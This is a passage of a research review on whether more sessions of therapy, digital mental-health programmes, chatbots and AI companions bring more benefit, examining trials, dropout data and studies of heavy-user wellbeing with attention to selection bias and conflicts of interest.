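Other researchers have found a more linear relationship between the number of sessions and improvement, especially in longer therapy. In Swedish data, Falkenström and colleagues found that the relationship was curved among primary-care patients but roughly linear among psychiatric patients, who had more sessions and improved more slowly. Nielsen and colleagues could fit their data adequately only with a model in which the number of sessions and improvement affected each other. Both accounts of the plateau therefore seem to be partly right.

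Some of the rapid early improvement may have little to do with therapy. *Examining childhood experiences and personality functioning as potential predictors* (2024) followed patients with anxiety disorders.

Symptom scores in that 2024 study fell by 0.28 between the initial assessment and the first session, by 0.07 over the next four sessions, and by about 0.05 for every five sessions after that. The first drop was nearly half as large as the average improvement over the whole of therapy (0.59). Progress therefore appears to plateau sharply if the curve starts at the initial assessment, but looks slow and fairly even if it starts at the first session.

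It is also unclear how satisfied people are when they leave. Researchers have mostly inferred satisfaction from the fact that therapy ended, and Bone and colleagues list clients' own views of what is good enough as a question for future research. Kivlighan and colleagues found that early endings were associated with better wellbeing but not with improvement in symptoms or daily functioning. In the 2015 British data, about one patient in five ended therapy by agreement without reliable improvement. Some may have been content, while others may have reached a limit, or given up and agreed to stop out of politeness.

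Comparisons of this kind can even make therapy look harmful. *Sick leave patterns before and after commencement of psychological therapy* (2026) compared people who had started therapy with a control group, weighting the groups to make them more alike at the start. A year later, people who had attended more than 12 sessions had about 2.1 times the control group's odds of taking more than 14 days of sick leave in six months. People who had attended one or two sessions had 0.8 times the control group's odds. But people whose problems persisted probably stayed in therapy longer, and weighting based on the starting point can't fully correct for that.

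### When researchers set the length

When clients are randomly assigned a number of sessions, how fast they improve can't determine how long they stay. In their 1996 trial, Barkham and colleagues assigned 212 clients, most of them depressed, to 8 or 16 sessions. Under the dose-effect account, both groups should look the same after session 8, but the eight-session group was ahead on the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire, though not on a measure of problems in relationships.

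People who improve quickly could not have chosen the shorter therapy, so selection doesn't explain this result. Perhaps a deadline makes clients and therapists work faster, or perhaps people rate themselves more favourably at the end of therapy than halfway through. In either case, progress in the first half of a long therapy is a poor predictor of what a short one would achieve.

A larger body of evidence comes from *meta-regression*, which treats each trial as one data point and tests whether trials with more sessions found larger benefits. Cuijpers, Huibers and colleagues (2013), in *How much psychotherapy is needed to treat depression?*, applied this method to 70 trials with 5,403 patients and found only a small association between the number of sessions and benefit. According to Cuijpers and Karyotaki (2021), in *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression*, the association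 was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other features of the trials. *Amount and frequency of psychotherapy as predictors of treatment* (2024) extended the analysis to 176 trials with 15,158 participants and found no relationship between benefit and either the number of sessions or the total time with a therapist.

Neither account of the plateau quite predicts this. Even on the good-enough-level account, clients assigned more sessions should improve more on average, because slow improvers get time to catch up. The three imaginary clients would average 7 points after 4 sessions, 10 after 8 and 12 after 16. Differences between trials could easily hide the 2-point gain from 8 to 16 sessions. If the deadline effect in Barkham's trial is general, it would shrink the gains further.

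Selection can also bias comparisons between trials. Trials assign patients to therapy at random, but researchers choose how many sessions each trial offers and may plan longer treatment for more difficult conditions. National Elf Service's *More frequent psychotherapy may lead to better depression outcomes, says new meta-analysis*, which discusses the 2013 results, notes that a separate meta-analysis of chronic depression did find greater improvement with more sessions. The meta-regressions are therefore reasonable evidence against large benefits from routinely lengthening therapy for depression, but weak evidence that a particular patient should stop.

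Clinical guidelines still have to recommend a number of sessions. CANMAT, the Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments, acknowledges in its 2023 depression guideline that the relationship between sessions and improvement "remains unclear", and suggests 12 to 16 sessions for most patients. It bases such figures on how many sessions it takes for at least half of patients to respond. That is sensible for planning a service, but if the good-enough-level account is right, the figure reflects how fast typical patients improve, and patients who improve more slowly may need more sessions.

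### The same sessions in half the time

The 2013 meta-regression found a much larger association with frequency. With the total number of sessions held constant, trials offering two sessions a week had an effect size 0.45 higher than trials offering one. The 2024 analysis found a difference of 0.60, but it was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other features of the trials.

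*The effects of once- versus twice-weekly sessions on psychotherapy outcomes* (Bruijniks, Lemmens and colleagues, 2020) tested this directly by assigning 200 adults with depression, at nine Dutch mental health centres, to sessions once or twice a week. Both groups could have 16 sessions at their assigned pace, then up to four more at fortnightly intervals. Half of each group received CBT and the rest interpersonal psychotherapy, which focuses on relationships and life changes. Patients who started treatment attended 16.5 sessions on average, with no difference between the two schedules.

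Six months after starting, the twice-weekly group scored 3.85 points lower than the weekly group on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 63, an effect size of 0.55. Among patients receiving CBT, 60% of the twice-weekly group had improved reliably, compared with 44% of the weekly group. The figures for interpersonal psychotherapy were 53% and 32%. The researchers had expected patients to remember more between sessions that were closer together, though a closer relationship with the therapist could also explain the result.

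The advantage of twice-weekly sessions did not last. *Long-term outcomes of once weekly v. twice weekly sessions* (Bruijniks, Hollon and colleagues, 2024) reported a gap in depression scores of 3.17 points at nine months, 0.72 at twelve and 1.46 at twenty-four. The last two gaps were too small to distinguish from chance, and relapse rates did not differ. More than a third of participants had no depression score at two years, so a modest lasting difference remains possible. *Cost-effectiveness of twice-weekly versus once-weekly sessions* (Bosmans, Bruijniks and colleagues, 2023) concluded that twice-weekly sessions were not cost-effective over the long term.

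Both groups had about the same number of sessions, yet their outcomes differed for several months, so a description of dose needs at least the total and the rate. The same applies to chatbots. A total of 300 minutes in a month could mean ten half-hour conversations or one five-hour conversation overnight, and a graph of benefit against total minutes would show the same dose for both users.

The result also depends on when welfare is measured. The schedules look equivalent at two years, but the twice-weekly patients were less depressed for part of the first year. Measuring welfare only at the endpoint would miss that difference.

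### What dropout can mean

The twice-weekly schedule also halved the number of non-completers in the Dutch trial, from 32 to 16. But "non-completer" covered several situations. Of the 48 non-completers across both schedules, 14 withdrew or lost contact, 9 never started, and 20 switched to another treatment or changed their antidepressants. Two received a different schedule from the one assigned, and three had no therapist available.

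Three of the people who never started treatment said they felt better and no longer wanted it, and Bruijniks and colleagues counted them as non-completers. Four others stopped before session 12 because their therapists considered the treatment a success, but the researchers counted them as completers.

Dropout rates in large studies of therapy usually fall between 20% and 35%, according to *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* (Saxon, Firth and Barkham, 2016). The study covered 4,034 patients at one British service who began with at least moderate depression and attended 2 to 20 sessions of CBT or counselling. Of these, 31.3% left without completing therapy. The study excluded anyone who came only once, so the full dropout rate was probably higher.

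| | Completed therapy | Left early |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of sessions | 8 | 4 |
| Average fall in PHQ-9 score | 8.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Average final PHQ-9 score | 8.1 | 15.5 |
| Recovered | 60.2% | 12.2% |
| Got reliably worse | 1.1% | 3.4% |

Most of the people who left early were still unwell. Their depression was still fairly severe on average, and they had been improving more slowly than the completers, by roughly 0.7 points a session compared with 1.1. The idea that people leave once they are well enough better describes those who agree with a therapist to finish, who count as completers however few sessions they attend.

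Session counts alone don't show whether someone left early or completed therapy. Before session 8, about 1,100 people left early and about 1,300 completed therapy.

Saxon and colleagues estimate that patients who left therapy early improved 6 points less on the PHQ-9, after adjustment for differences between patients. They recommend greater effort to keep people in therapy, which may well help some of them. But part of the difference must arise because a lack of improvement gives patients a reason to leave, while recovery gives them a reason to agree on an ending. The trial of session frequency doesn't resolve this, because its schedules differed in more than how many people stayed.

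### What a retention figure hides

The published percentages are enough to sort all 4,034 patients by whether they stayed to the agreed end and whether they recovered.

| | Better (recovered) | Not better (not recovered) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 1,669 | 1,103 | 2,772 |
| Left | 154 | 1,108 | 1,262 |
| Total | 1,823 | 2,211 | 4,034 |

The service's retention rate was 69%, but only 45% of its patients recovered. Retention counts the 1,103 people who stayed without recovering as successes and the 154 who recovered and left as failures. Almost exactly as many people stayed without recovering as left without recovering. (Some people in the "not better" column had improved, though not enough to pass the strict test. About 43 of those who left and 30 of those who stayed had got reliably worse.)

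Retention was also a weak guide to which therapists were doing well. Saxon and colleagues identified eight therapists whose patients improved significantly more than average and ten whose patients improved significantly less. Among patients of the better therapists, 74% completed therapy, compared with 66% among patients of the worse ones. Of those who completed it, 78% recovered with the better therapists and 37% with the worse ones.

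## Does more use of a mental-health app bring more benefit?

Many developers and researchers of mental-health apps have assumed that more use brings more benefit. On that assumption, reminders, badges and rewards for daily use are almost part of the treatment, because they raise the dose.

In *Beyond Usage Time*, Meyer, Betz and colleagues (2026) dispute that more use brings more benefit in *digital therapeutics*, which are treatment programmes that people follow online or on a phone, most of them versions of CBT. They accept the idea of dose but object to the field measuring it in minutes of use, which they compare to measuring a drug by how long the patient holds the tablet.

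### From opening the app to using the skill

Meyer and colleagues describe four stages between using a programme and benefiting from it. For example, a man using a programme for depression might work through a lesson for people who keep cancelling plans.

- *Exposure* is activity on the platform, such as log-ins and minutes. He opens the lesson and spends 20 minutes on it.
- *Engagement*, in their usage, is the quality of his involvement with the active content. He writes down the last three invitations he refused and what he feared would happen if he went.
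- *Acquisition* is learning the skill. A week later, he notices himself predicting a miserable evening and questions the prediction without any help.
- *Enactment* is using the skill in daily life. On Friday he goes to a colleague's leaving drinks.

The usage log contains 20 minutes for the first evening and nothing for Friday. The log would look the same if he had left the lesson open while watching television. If the lesson worked, he has less reason to open the app again, so his recorded use may fall as his life improves.

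More time in a mental-health app helps only if it moves the user to the next stage of learning an exercise and using it in daily life. Someone who hasn't understood the exercise may need to repeat it, but someone who has mastered it in the app and never used it elsewhere needs to try it in a real situation.

Three of the four authors work for GAIA, a German company that develops such programmes, and one of them is its chief executive. GAIA also paid for the article. The fourth author, Wolfgang Lutz, is at the University of Trier and declares no conflict of interest. GAIA has a stake in the argument because Meyer and colleagues object to reimbursement rules that count people as dropouts after a few inactive weeks, and a company whose customers often stop early would do better without such rules. The four stages are still a sensible description, but they don't show how much extra use helps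 in practice.

### Early improvement with deprexis

Much of the evidence in the article comes from deprexis, GAIA's online programme for depression. *A machine learning ensemble to predict treatment outcomes following an Internet intervention* describes it as having ten modules on subjects such as relaxation and problem-solving, with relatively little human support.

In the first randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a Novel Integrative Online Treatment for Depression (Deprexis)* (2009), people who used the programme improved by about 6 points on the Beck Depression Inventory, while people on a waiting list did not improve. The effect size was 0.64 among those who completed the questionnaires before and after treatment, but about 0.30 among all participants. About 80% of users felt that the programme had helped, but only about a quarter improved enough that they no longer reported being depressed.

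Meyer and colleagues report that many deprexis users improved substantially within the first few weeks, whether or not they finished the programme, and that early improvement was associated with lasting benefit over three years. They also cite *Defining and Predicting Patterns of Early Response in a Web-Based Intervention* (Lutz, Arndt and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that some users improve quickly and then gain little from further use.

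This is good evidence that not everyone needs to finish the programme. It is much weaker evidence about people who are still depressed after the first few weeks, because someone who has already recovered has little to gain from a tenth module. Some of the people who stopped early and felt better would have recovered without deprexis. The trial compared everyone offered the programme with everyone on the waiting list, so it doesn't show how much the programme helped those who stopped early.

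Timing may matter too. In one large analysis that Meyer and colleagues cite, one group used a programme heavily at first, then quickly stopped, and improved more than groups with higher total use. Perhaps people learn best when they have just decided to seek help, or perhaps this group stopped because they were better, like the people in the therapy studies who left satisfied.

### Digital therapy for psychosis

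Trials that offer different amounts of treatment avoid part of this problem, because the researchers choose the amount. *Dose-response relationship in digital psychological therapies for people with psychosis* (Fialho, Yiend and colleagues, 2025) combined 19 randomised trials of web, phone, computer and virtual-reality treatments. On average, the treatments reduced symptoms slightly, with an effect size of −0.14 (negative means fewer symptoms).

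They then tested whether the effect depended on any of six components of dose: the planned number of sessions, session length, total therapy time, sessions per week, the number of weeks, and the average number of sessions attended. None had a statistically significant relationship with benefit.

Fialho and colleagues urge caution because the trials were few, small and very different. But they argue that the margins of error are so narrow that bigger studies would probably not find an effect either. The margins look narrow mainly because each estimate is for a single extra session, minute or week. Multiplying three of the estimates by ten gives a better idea of which effects the data can rule out.

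| Change in dose | Estimated change in effect size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 more sessions | −0.001 | −0.014 to 0.013 |
| 10 more minutes per session | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.12 |
| 10 more weeks | −0.004 | −0.18 to 0.17 |

The average benefit was only 0.14, so the data are compatible with ten more weeks either doubling the benefit or cancelling it. The estimate for sessions is much more precise, but it comes from fitting a straight line to programmes that ranged from 6 to 250 sessions, with a median of 16. The 250-session programme was apparently a phone app that prompted people to do a 90-second exercise three times a day. A trial so far from the others has a large influence on the line, and a 90-second exercise is hardly the same dose as an hour of virtual reality.

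The review therefore does not support the idea that longer digital treatment works better, but it could easily have missed a worthwhile effect. In addition, more than half of the trials tested treatments aimed at cognitive problems, so symptoms may have been the wrong outcome to measure for any benefit of a higher dose.

### The heaviest users of Ash

The largest study on the other side is of Ash, a chatbot made by the American company Slingshot AI. In *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*, Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026) used *k-means clustering* to sort users into five groups based on similarities in eight features of how they used the app. The researchers chose the names for the groups themselves.

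| Group | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Early Dropouts | 52.2% | 53,600 |
| Weekly Users | 25.3% | 26,000 |
| Concentrated Users | 16.8% | 17,300 |
| Intensive Users | 4.1% | 4,200 |
| Power Users | 1.6% | 1,600 |

Power Users used the app most, and Concentrated Users apparently used it in short bursts. As in therapy, people who stopped early were not necessarily dissatisfied.

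Depression improved more in the groups that used Ash more. Wolfe and colleagues found this pattern first among 298 people who completed the PHQ-9 at the start and after three weeks, then among 23,813 people whose scores they estimated with an AI model. In the larger group, the effect size was −0.54 for Power Users and −0.13 for Early Dropouts. If the estimated scores varied as much as measured scores do among Ash users (a standard deviation of about 6.4), those are improvements of about 3.4 and 0.8 points on the PHQ-9.

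That considerable difference is evidence against the claim that extra use adds nothing. But only 298 people, 0.3% of the sample, had measured scores, and they were divided among five groups. If they were spread in the same proportions as all users, only about five would be Power Users. The 298 are also unlikely to be typical, because in earlier research on another app, people whose depression did not improve stopped completing the PHQ-9 sooner than people who got better.

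The estimated scores avoid the problem of unanswered questionnaires but introduce others. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) later tested a model that estimates PHQ-9 scores from conversations with Ash, though Wolfe and colleagues may have used a different version. For 422 people whose conversations were not in its training data, the model's estimates were wrong by 4 points on average and correlated with the real scores at 0.67. The estimates were also too close to the middle of the scale, and the model put only one of the 29 people with minimal depression in the right category.

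A model that ranks people accurately by severity can still be poor at measuring whether one person has changed. Tieleman and colleagues say their model needs to be tested on change within individuals before anyone relies on it for alerts. They note that its average error is close to the 5-point change that clinicians generally consider meaningful.

Errors of this kind might make heavy users appear to improve more than light users. Suppose that everyone improves by 5 points, but the model detects 80% of the improvement in heavy users and only 20% in light users, because it has less text from them. It would report improvements of 4 points and 1 point, roughly the ratio that Wolfe and colleagues found. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the similar pattern in the measured scores is some evidence against it. A model that reads conversations also can't score someone who felt better and stopped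 talking to Ash.

Even with perfect scores, the study could not show whether using Ash more caused people to improve, because it had no control group and people chose how much to use the app. Four of the six authors (Su, Tieleman, Hull and Stamatis) are Slingshot employees who own shares in the company. GAIA's staff argue that light use can be a success, while Slingshot's staff report that heavy users improve most, and each conclusion suits the company whose staff reached it. However, Wolfe and colleagues warn against treating session counts as the main measure of engagement.

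### Days, minutes and messages

Two other studies of Ash also link more use to more benefit, but suggest a weaker relationship. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 people who began with at least moderate depression or anxiety. Of these, 147 (48%) were non-responders. Among the 158 whose health was improving, those who used Ash on more days or for more minutes in a given fortnight also tended to have a larger fall in PHQ-9 score over that fortnight. This study also had no control group.

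*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* covered 1,284 people surveyed at the start and after four weeks. After adjustment for starting scores, people with ten more active days scored 0.27 points higher on life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers used the logarithm of minutes, as Howard did with therapy sessions, and estimated that people with twice the total minutes scored only 0.13 points higher. The number of messages did not predict life satisfaction, sleep, relationships or how often people left home.

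No single measure of use explained more than about 1.2% of the remaining variation in any of those four outcomes. The sample also left out anyone who had stopped answering by week four, whether they had recovered or given up.

The logged minutes probably include a lot of time when nobody was using the app, even though sessions were capped at 120 minutes. The median user logged 2,341 minutes over the 28 days, or about 84 minutes a day, but sent only about 18 messages a day.

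The researchers conclude that encouraging people to return regularly may help more than encouraging long conversations. A small study of another chatbot found nearly the opposite. In *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health*, McAlister, Jewell and Huberty (2026) grouped 112 users of an app called Mental by how long their sessions were and how evenly they were spaced. People with long, clustered sessions had the lowest depression scores, averaging 3.5 out of 24, and people with brief, evenly spaced sessions had the highest, averaging 10.6.

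McAlister and colleagues measured symptoms only once, so people may make frequent short visits because they feel bad every day. The same doubt applies to the advice to return regularly, and neither pattern of use is a good reason to send reminders.

### What the randomised trials can say

Trials of generative-AI apps have mostly tested whether an app helps, not how much people need to use it. For example, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested whether a chatbot called Therabot helped 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder.

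Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to a wellbeing app called Flourish or to a waiting list for six weeks. The app combines a chatbot with short activities, such as complimenting a friend. By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive emotion than those on the waiting list, with an effect size of 0.33. They also reported slightly less loneliness and slightly more belonging and resilience. Depression, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly between the groups, though a mental-health problem was not the reason these students had joined the study.

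The researchers asked students to use Flourish at least two days a week, and 43% did so throughout. Students used it for only roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week, so a little use can apparently bring a small benefit. The trial doesn't show whether a third day would have added anything, because everyone with the app received the same instruction. Comparing students who met the target with those who didn't would reintroduce selection effects.

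Even the amount of use is uncertain. Students copied their totals from the app into a survey. The paper reports an average of 3.5 days a week, but its fortnightly figures work out to about 2.6. Two of the authors are employees and directors of the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares. The trial ran in autumn 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o models, which are now several generations old.

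*AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing the effect of extra use. The researchers randomly assigned 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to Limbic Care, a generative-AI app, or to digital CBT workbooks. People used the app 2.4 times as often as the workbooks and for 3.8 times as long. The company that makes the app said it was "as safe and effective" as the workbooks at six weeks, so the much greater use had brought no clear extra benefit.

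The trial doesn't isolate the effect of time, because an hour with a chatbot is a different treatment from an hour with a workbook. Perhaps the chatbot taught less per minute and the extra minutes made up for it. But the trial is a useful warning against assuming that a redesign that increases use also increases benefit.

The same company also has evidence in favour of more use. In Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI-Enabled Therapy Support Tool Improves Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, English patients who used Limbic Care more often alongside therapy benefited more. But those patients chose how often to use it, and the most motivated may also have worked hardest at their therapy.

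In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial of mindfulness training, people typically sent seven messages per conversation to one version of the chatbot and three to another. The researchers reported this as a difference in use and declined to interpret it as a clinical response.

### When more use should help

None of these studies randomly assigned people to use the same chatbot different amounts, so the case for more use in particular situations is based partly on the four stages and partly on evidence from other treatments.

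One such situation is when someone has only half learned a skill. Fialho and colleagues cite a trial of a computerised treatment for paranoia, which trains people to interpret ambiguous situations less fearfully. Its effects became evident after the third session. A person who stopped after the first might have missed nearly all the benefit, so a reminder to do the second would have been worth sending. Some of Ash's Early Dropouts were probably in this position. Tieleman and colleagues cite eight digital health studies, with more than 100,000 participants, in which the median person stayed for only five and a half days, which is little time to learn and practise anything difficult.

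People with severe problems may also need more treatment. Fialho and colleagues describe a study of face-to-face CBT for psychosis in which symptoms took at least 15 sessions to change significantly and were least frequent around session 25. Their own review didn't find such a pattern in digital treatment, but it was too imprecise to rule one out. But more time in an app is a poor solution if the app is the wrong treatment. Post-traumatic stress disorder, for example, rarely responded to low-intensity CBT in the English records, so someone with it probably needs a therapist more than another month of self-help.

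Relapse is different because the person may already know what to do. Someone who learned to challenge gloomy predictions two years ago may need an hour to review that skill after losing a job. Meyer and colleagues consider this kind of return a sensible new dose, and they note that many people use digital programmes in bursts, when stress or symptoms get worse. An app can support this by keeping old exercises easy to find, without asking people to come back every day in the meantime.

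## Do heavy users of AI assistants and companions fare worse?

Heavy users of AI companions tend to report more loneliness and lower wellbeing than light users. Among users of general assistants, the difference is small or absent. Establishing whether extra use causes these differences is much harder. Only one trial described here tested this by taking AI away from regular users, and its participants became slightly less lonely.

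Mental-health apps are meant to reduce symptoms, but most people who talk to an assistant or companion have no symptoms that a questionnaire could track. Researchers therefore mostly measure loneliness (the feeling of being isolated) and general wellbeing. Someone can see people every day and still feel lonely, so some researchers also ask participants how much time they spend with others.

### Which comes first?

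For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They were trying to find out whether lonely people turn to chatbots or chatbots make people lonely. A single survey can't show which, but repeated surveys let researchers check whether a rise in chatbot use tends to come before or after a rise in loneliness.

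They found signs of both, but on different measures. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

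Perhaps the single question detected short-lived feelings that the broader measure missed. But a single question is also a noisier measure, and using two measures gives researchers two chances to find an effect. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* makes a stronger claim, reporting that even small increases in use affected loneliness. The result on the broader measure is a good reason not to claim that much.

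Even if heavy chatbot use clearly came before loneliness, that would not show that the use caused it. A woman who moves to a new city in March might start chatting to an AI within a week but not feel properly lonely until June, when the novelty of the city has worn off. The move would have caused both her chatbot use and her loneliness.

### A year on Character.AI

Users of companion chatbots are a sensible group to check for harm from heavy use. Researchers at Stanford have studied Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and characters they have made up themselves. In their first study, people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower wellbeing. The link was strongest among those who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports this link as a correlation of −0.47. Taken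 literally, that would account for about 22% of the variation in wellbeing, which is a lot for one survey question. But people who mainly want company from a chatbot probably lack company already, which may explain some of the correlation.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured use in three ways, none of them a count of hours: how far chatbots had become part of the person's daily life (*interaction intensity*), how much the person used them for companionship, and how much the person confided in them.

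Continued use was associated with very slightly lower wellbeing. After adjustment, people whose interaction intensity was one standard deviation higher at the second survey, a year after the first, scored about 0.08 standard deviations lower on wellbeing. Heavy use at the first survey did not directly predict lower wellbeing at the second when the researchers accounted for initial wellbeing and later use.

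Zhang and colleagues' coefficients suggest that lower contact with other people explains a little over a quarter of the link, although they conclude that it is the main explanation. One standard deviation more interaction intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time spent with people in person, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives 0.024, the part of the link explained by contact. The remainder fell just short of statistical significance, which doesn't show that it is zero.

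The first survey also had no question about how much time people spent with others, so the study can't show that anyone's social contact fell. The results would look the same if the people who kept talking to chatbots had always seen few others.

The study lost 63% of its sample, mostly because about 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the website that recruited them, and could not be reached. Of the roughly 478 who remained on the site, 439 (92%) took part again. However, the people who used chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to return, and so were those with the highest wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for this, but a correction is limited when the missing people include many of the heaviest users.

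The study also found that people who used chatbots intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and confided in them more. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the second survey, 173 had originally described their use in terms of companionship, and 217 did so a year later. Equal hours of use in the first and second years may therefore reflect different kinds of use.

### Minutes from the logs

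*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) compares survey answers with records of use, whereas most surveys ask people how much they use AI. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, and the comparison uses the March answers. Active minutes, active days, number of conversations and length of time as a user had almost no association with life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge or people's sense of their own capabilities. Heavier users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with life, though higher incomes could explain that.

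虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the full report, adds that the heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not have significantly lower wellbeing either, though these groups were small. If the percentages refer to the whole March sample, the groups had about 110 and 22 people. With 22 people, the margin of error around the average is about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, so the comparison could detect only a large harm. Changes in use between March and September were also mostly unrelated to changes in wellbeing.

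Wellbeing was more closely related to what Anthropic calls *intentionality*, or whether people use AI deliberately and feel in control of how much they use it. In March, 86% of people said using AI was a deliberate choice, while 38% said they sometimes turned to it out of habit. Intentionality correlated with self-knowledge (0.36), relationships (0.29), capabilities (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17).

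The comparison somewhat favored intentionality over minutes. People rated their own intentionality and wellbeing in the same survey, and those who tend to rate themselves highly will do so on both. Minutes came from a log, so they were not subject to this bias. When Anthropic adjusted for generous self-rating, intentionality's links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but the other two weakened. Feeling in control of one's habits is also arguably part of wellbeing, so some correlation between intentionality and wellbeing is almost guaranteed.

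The logs are also limited to Claude, so someone who spends three hours a day with ChatGPT and ten minutes with Claude would count as a light user. Measuring total use this roughly would make any real relationship between use and wellbeing look weaker than it is.

Anthropic wrote its own wellbeing questions, and Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, said it would have been "fairly easy" to use validated ones. According to Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026), the company itself says the study can't show whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing affects AI use, or something else affects both. (One of the four wellbeing scores did fall over the six months, people's sense of their own capabilities, which has more to do with learning than with loneliness.)

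The study is decent evidence that time spent with Claude is a poor way to identify struggling users, but weaker evidence that the time does no harm. If the most capable and contented people also find the most uses for an assistant, their wellbeing could hide a modest harm from heavy use.

### Random assignment, voluntary minutes

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 adults, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. They did not randomly assign how long people talked.

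A later version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. The first version reported several, such as slightly less loneliness with voice than with text. But that analysis adjusted for how long people talked, which the assigned condition had affected. Adjusting for something that happens after random assignment can undo the balance that randomization creates between groups.

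People who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer were lonelier at the end of the trial, spent less time with others, and showed more dependence and more problematic use. This was true even after the researchers adjusted for each person's scores at the start. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28.

This second finding is correlational. Suppose 100 people all start the trial with a loneliness score of 2.2, about the real average on a scale from 1 to 4. In the second week, 20 of them lose some of their usual company, perhaps because a flatmate moves out or a relationship ends. Their loneliness rises to 2.7, and they begin talking to the chatbot for 12 minutes a day. The other 80 stay at 2.2 and talk to it for 4 minutes a day. The heavier users finish half a point lonelier, although the chatbot did not affect anyone's loneliness.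 Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not remove this difference, because everyone started with the same score.

One small piece of evidence from the trial avoids this problem. People randomly assigned the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned text. If the extra minutes did much harm, the expressive-voice group should have fared worse, but the later analysis found no significant sign that it did. This is a weak test, because the groups differed by less than two minutes a day and a voice may affect people in other ways. Daily use was also very short in both groups. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companions as with assistants such as ChatGPT.

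Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, and so did time spent with other people. Everyone had a chatbot, so there was no group without one for comparison, and the season could explain both changes.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did include a control group and found no significant overall effect of talking to a chatbot on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported greater effects on their dealings with family and friends. But the study did not randomly assign people's desire for connection, just as the MIT trial did not assign how many minutes people chose to spend with the chatbot, so neither pattern establishes cause.

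### Fourteen days without AI

In these trials, researchers gave people a chatbot. This design works for studying new users, but it can't show how AI affects someone who has relied on it for two years. In the trial mentioned earlier, Zhao and colleagues instead took people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked their AI assistants for either one day or fourteen.

A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the other group, which is a small difference. If scores follow a bell curve and the groups are otherwise alike, a randomly chosen person from the fourteen-day group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53 times in 100.

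Two weeks after access returned, the difference was 0.16. The margins of error, calculated from the published p-values, are about 0.09 for the earlier figure and 0.13 for this one, so the benefit may not have grown at all. But the difference apparently did not vanish as soon as people could use AI again.

The reason it lasted is less clear. People in the fourteen-day group said they were still using AI less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. They also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Neither difference had been significant at the end of the block. There was still no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing.

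A few features of the trial might have exaggerated its effects. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for fourteen days, and some may have expected to feel more connected as a result. Those who completed the fourteen days received an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for one day, which may be why 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey and only 74% of the one-day group did. If the lower bonus led people with busy social lives to drop out of the one-day group, that group would have looked lonelier at the end than it really was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for uneven dropout and got similar results, but reweighting can only adjust for characteristics they measured.

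Other features would make the effect look too small. Of the people in the fourteen-day group who completed the final survey, 19% had broken the rules at some point. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the people most attached to it.

### What the trial says about dose

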